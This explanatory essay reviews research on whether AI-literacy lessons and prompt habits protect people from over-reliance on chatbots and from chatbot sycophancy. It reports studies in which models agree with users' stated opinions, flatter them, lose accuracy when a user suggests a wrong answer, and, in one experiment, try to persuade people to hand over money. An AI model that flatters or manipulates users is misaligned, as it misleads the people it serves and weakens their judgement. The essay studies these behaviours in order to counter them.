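A lesson can explain how chatbots go wrong and let people practise dealing with it, which a one-sentence banner can't do. But people may leave a lesson feeling better informed and then behave as they did before. Researchers therefore have to record what people do afterwards as well as what they say.

### A four-minute lesson

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested a short written lesson on 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19. They randomly assigned some students to read only a general introduction to ChatGPT. The others read the same introduction plus sections on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of real mistakes. The full lesson took an average of 4.3 minutes to read.

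All the students then tried eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. The researchers had chosen four puzzles that GPT-4o solved correctly and four that it got wrong in a believable way. Students could accept ChatGPT's answer, or reject it and choose from four others.

| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers | 55.9% | 48.7% |
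| Rejected ChatGPT's right answers | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The lesson made students reject significantly more right answers (p = 0.025), but it didn't significantly reduce how many wrong answers they accepted. The second result is very imprecise, as the published figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 27 percentage points in acceptance of wrong answers to a rise of about 13. The researchers also excluded five students who had rushed through the lesson. This removed careless readers from only one group, which may have made the lesson look better than it was.

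Students who read the full lesson were more likely to say they now understood how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but their decisions showed no sign of that understanding.

When students in either group rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they found the right one in only 22 of 69 cases (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would have produced 25%. Doubting ChatGPT did not help much unless students could also solve the puzzle.

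Short texts don't always fail. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

### Rejecting bad advice or rejecting everything

Lessons in resistance usually aim to stop people from accepting bad advice. But that is only one of the four things that can happen when someone receives advice:

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
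|---|---|---|
| Good advice | Gets useful help | Misses out on useful help |
| Bad advice | Is misled | Avoids a mistake |

In a study by Bo and colleagues, one novice programmer believed that because a program used only six features, it could not be overfitting, which means learning quirks of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. The less sycophantic chatbot corrected this, but the student ignored the correction and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed.

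A lesson can seem to work by making people reject all advice, good or bad. Suppose people accept 80% of good advice and 60% of bad advice before a lesson, and none of either after it. In a trial that offered only bad advice, the lesson would look perfectly effective, even though discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, would have fallen from 20 percentage points to zero.

The table shows the same calculation on real data. The last two rows come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that varied how an interface displayed an AI's advice.

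| Group | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, general introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Students, full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |
| One interface | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points |
| Another interface | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points |

The two interfaces led people to follow the AI at quite different rates, but people were about equally bad at telling its good advice from its bad. Among the students, discernment was 10.5 points lower after the full lesson, with a margin of error of roughly 25 points, assuming the two acceptance rates vary independently between students. The lesson may not have harmed discernment, but there is no sign that it helped.

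General distrust does more harm as chatbots improve. In the puzzle experiment, ChatGPT was right half the time by design. If it had been right 90% of the time and students had accepted its answers at the same rates, those who read the general introduction would have made the right decision about 77% of the time, compared with 62% for those who read the full lesson.

Like good advice, a chatbot's agreement is worth heeding when the user deserves it. Someone who learns to ignore every compliment will also ignore the chatbot when it correctly confirms that their sums add up or their complaint is fair.

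### Lessons that include practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more successful two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 discussed common faults in chatbots' answers. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a question would get a useful answer, tried it out and improved the question.

Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 who had attended and 40 who hadn't, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each worksheet included a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

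| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a good suggested question | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Used a poor suggested question | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up after using a poor question | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Unlike the Estonian students, these pupils became more sceptical mainly where scepticism was useful. Pupils who took the workshop used good questions 22.9 points more often than poor ones, compared with 12.5 points for pupils who did not, although this difference was not statistically significant. The clearest change was that workshop pupils asked follow-up questions about twice as often as the others.

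The evidence is weaker than the number of pupils suggests. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so those classes may have already been better at science. The statistical tests treated pupils as independent even though classmates had the same teachers and lessons, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. The workshop also did not cover sycophancy.

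Before the science problems, pupils also filled in two questionnaires. One asked about their attitudes to AI, including how much they trusted it and how useful they found it. The other asked how well they monitor and manage their own learning. Neither predicted how pupils used the chatbot, and their correlations with final scores were 0.01 and 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.18. A teacher could not have used either questionnaire to pick out the pupils who needed help. But the AI questionnaire was mostly about attitudes, so these results don't directly test whether pupils know how skilled they are.

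*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the United States that measured resistance to persuasion. The 274 adults either watched a video on the history of AI or spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. The players predicted the next word in a text, imitated model answers and chose the responses that would earn the highest reward. Everyone then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to a children's charity, another tried to get money from people for no stated reason, and the third steered them towards particular hotels.

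Playing the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (95% interval 4% to 65%). If half the people who watched the video gave in, about 37% of the players would have. No real money changed hands, which may have made people more generous or less careful.

The lesson made people less persuaded by the charity as well as by the chatbot that had no good reason to ask. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did, which Fan and colleagues see as a sign of discernment. But they accept that the lesson seems to have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative. The lesson may have worked partly like the Estonian text, but more strongly.

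Self-ratings were again a poor guide to resistance. Players rated their AI literacy higher than the video group did, but people with higher ratings were not persuaded significantly less. Players also found the hotel chatbot more persuasive than the video group did, although fewer of them chose the hotels it promoted. The lesson seems to have made people less likely to follow the chatbot's recommendations without making it seem less convincing.

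*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that lessons about AI should expose people to its failures, because knowing about them in the abstract is not enough. It relies on research that didn't involve chatbots, including a campaign that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, but that result doesn't show whether they became better at resisting it.

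### Leaving the user's opinion out of the question

Lessons could also teach people how to get less flattering answers from a chatbot. This could help even people who are easily swayed, because they would have less flattery to resist.

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute wrote 40 yes-or-no questions with no clear answer, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements, ranging from a plain claim to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and statements, and two AI judges scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

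Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answer was. Most answers were only mildly sycophantic, with a median score of 1.

Part of this gap may come from the scoring. The judges looked for excessive agreement and reluctance to disagree, but a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with, so the answer could score lower without being more balanced. In a further test that partly addresses this, the researchers gave the chatbots statements again but changed how the chatbots handled them. The scores below are estimates relative to the average, and lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

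| How the chatbot handled the statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answered it as written | 1.13 |
| Had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rephrased it as a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| Answered a question that another model had made from it | −0.55 |

In the third row, the conversation still included the user's opinion for the chatbot to agree with, but sycophancy fell more than it did with a direct instruction.

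The UK AI Security Institute's online research summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, recommends that users ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". But asking a question may not be enough if the user also states a preference. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to call a cat, and allowed only yes or no answers. When the user said "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", models agreed 24 points more often than when the user asked the same question without a stated preference. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

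Some newer models resist obvious requests for agreement. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, but 48 points more often than that neutral baseline when the user had settled on the name. A user who tested it with "right?" might conclude that it doesn't flatter, then mention a preference in passing and get flattery.

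Sounding unsure does not reliably protect users either. In Parikh's test, ending the sentence with "maybe?" produced 27 points more agreement than "right?" did. This may be partly because "maybe" makes the claim weaker, so a model can say yes to both names. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on factual questions and found the opposite, with unsure users swaying them least. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, it cut accuracy from about 57% to 28%.

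The safest habit is therefore to leave the opinion out of the prompt. Seo and colleagues also found that models answered more accurately when the user suggested the right answer, so leaving out a correct opinion may make the answer less accurate. But a user who wants to check an opinion gains little if the chatbot just repeats it.

Someone who has already revealed an opinion can still ask for the other side. In *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026), telling six models to consider what the answer would be under the opposite assumption reduced their sycophancy to nearly zero. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired.

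None of these four experiments had human users, so we don't know whether people who learn these habits keep them up or end up with better judgement. The first three also tested only single messages, and the fourth may have too. In the conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues studied, most sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so a user who opens with a neutral question and then argues with the answer may still get the chatbot to agree.

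Quarrels are a harder case. Maria can ask "Who was in the right?" without saying what she thinks, but her description of what happened will probably favour her. She could try writing it so that a stranger couldn't tell which sister she is.

### Most people chose the flattering chatbot

These habits help only people who want a less flattering answer. In another part of their research on how sycophantic AI affects human relationships, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The chatbots were unlabeled and came in random order, and participants then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to.

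People chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Many people therefore seem to choose a chatbot more for the conversation than for the advice. This is a problem for any defence that users have to switch on. If a "challenge me" setting halved flattery's influence on its users, and only the 45.4% who didn't choose the sycophantic chatbot switched it on, average influence would fall by less than a quarter. It would fall by even less if those users were already the least influenced by flattery.

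The experiment doesn't show that people would knowingly choose flattery. Nobody told participants which chatbot was sycophantic, and they had only three exchanges with each. The researchers asked which one they wanted to keep talking to, and participants might have chosen differently if asked which to consult about a serious decision. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether labels or warnings about the consequences would change people's choices. A course could also try to change those choices.

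### Designing a course and testing it

A course based on this evidence would spend little time on how chatbots work and much more on practice. Each part of the course has some support, but none has been shown to protect people from a sycophantic chatbot.

| What learners would do | Existing support | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a mixture of sound and flawed answers, with feedback | The French workshop, which practised similar skills | Whether it works for flattery |
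| See evidence that they have been swayed themselves | Lessons on fake experts in advertisements | Whether it works with chatbots at all |
| Write down their opinion privately before asking | People misremember their earlier opinions | Whether a record reduces the chatbot's influence |
| Ask without revealing their opinion, then ask for the other side | Experiments on chatbots' answers | Whether learners keep doing it and judge better |

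The second part is hard to teach honestly. If learners described the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side, they would learn only that it flatters. To show that the flattery sways people like them, the teacher could randomly give half the class a flattering chatbot and half a neutral one, then compare the two halves' average certainty. With 15 learners in each half, the margin of error would be about 0.7 standard deviations, so teachers would have to pool results from many classes.

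For the third part, learners should write their answer on paper, not in the chat, where a sycophantic chatbot could simply agree with it.

To test the course, researchers could randomly assign people to take it or to spend the same time on something equally engaging, and then randomly give each group a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The course works if flattery has a smaller effect on those who took it. A good trial would also do the following:

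- **Include cases where the user is right.** The course should reduce the confidence people gain from agreement when they are wrong, but not when they are right. Otherwise it has taught distrust, not discernment.
- **Record decisions.** Puppart and Aru's students felt better informed without deciding better, so learners' opinions of the course say little about whether it worked.
- **Wait before testing.** The workshop's effects had lasted two days, and Fan and colleagues tested people in the same session.
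- **Ask about self-rated resistance at the start.** Among people who did not take the course, this would show whether those who think they resist flattery do resist it better. Among the others, it would show whether those people gain less from the course, as people with large bias blind spots did in one training experiment.

Such a trial would have to be large. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, the difference between support and criticism was about 0.63 standard deviations for feeling in the right. Suppose flattery had an effect of that size and the course removed a third of it, or 0.21. With four equal groups, the standard error of the course's effect on flattery is 4 ÷ √N, where N is the total number of people. An 80% chance of detecting the effect therefore requires:

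N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.21)² ≈ 2,800 people

A trial would probably need more participants than that, because the effect of flattery compared with a neutral chatbot is likely to be smaller than 0.63. The three trials of lessons had 36, 116 and 274 participants.

### Should developers or users do the work?

Changing the chatbot protects people whether or not they think they need protection. A developer could add the instruction to rephrase statements as questions to every conversation, without users having to learn or remember anything. Someone convinced that flattery doesn't work on them would probably skip a voluntary course but would still get the less sycophantic answers. Simulations by Chandra and colleagues also support this approach. In them, a sycophantic chatbot generally misled even informed users more often than one that made things up without regard to their opinions.

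But users' preferences make it harder to rely on developers. If most people prefer sycophantic chatbots, a company that makes its chatbot less flattering may lose customers to one that doesn't. Regulation could remove that disadvantage if regulators can define sycophancy. Reducing sycophancy can also make a chatbot worse in other ways, as when Gemini 3.8 Flash began to ignore or distort what users said about their feelings.

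Education can work with any chatbot, including one whose developer has done nothing about flattery. It may also be the only way to change what people ask for. If a course led more people to prefer a chatbot that challenges them, developers would have less reason to build chatbots that flatter. Nobody seems to have tested whether a course would change that preference.

Some errors also start with the user. A chatbot that doesn't flatter could ask Maria for her sister's side of the story, but Maria would have to be willing to give it fairly.
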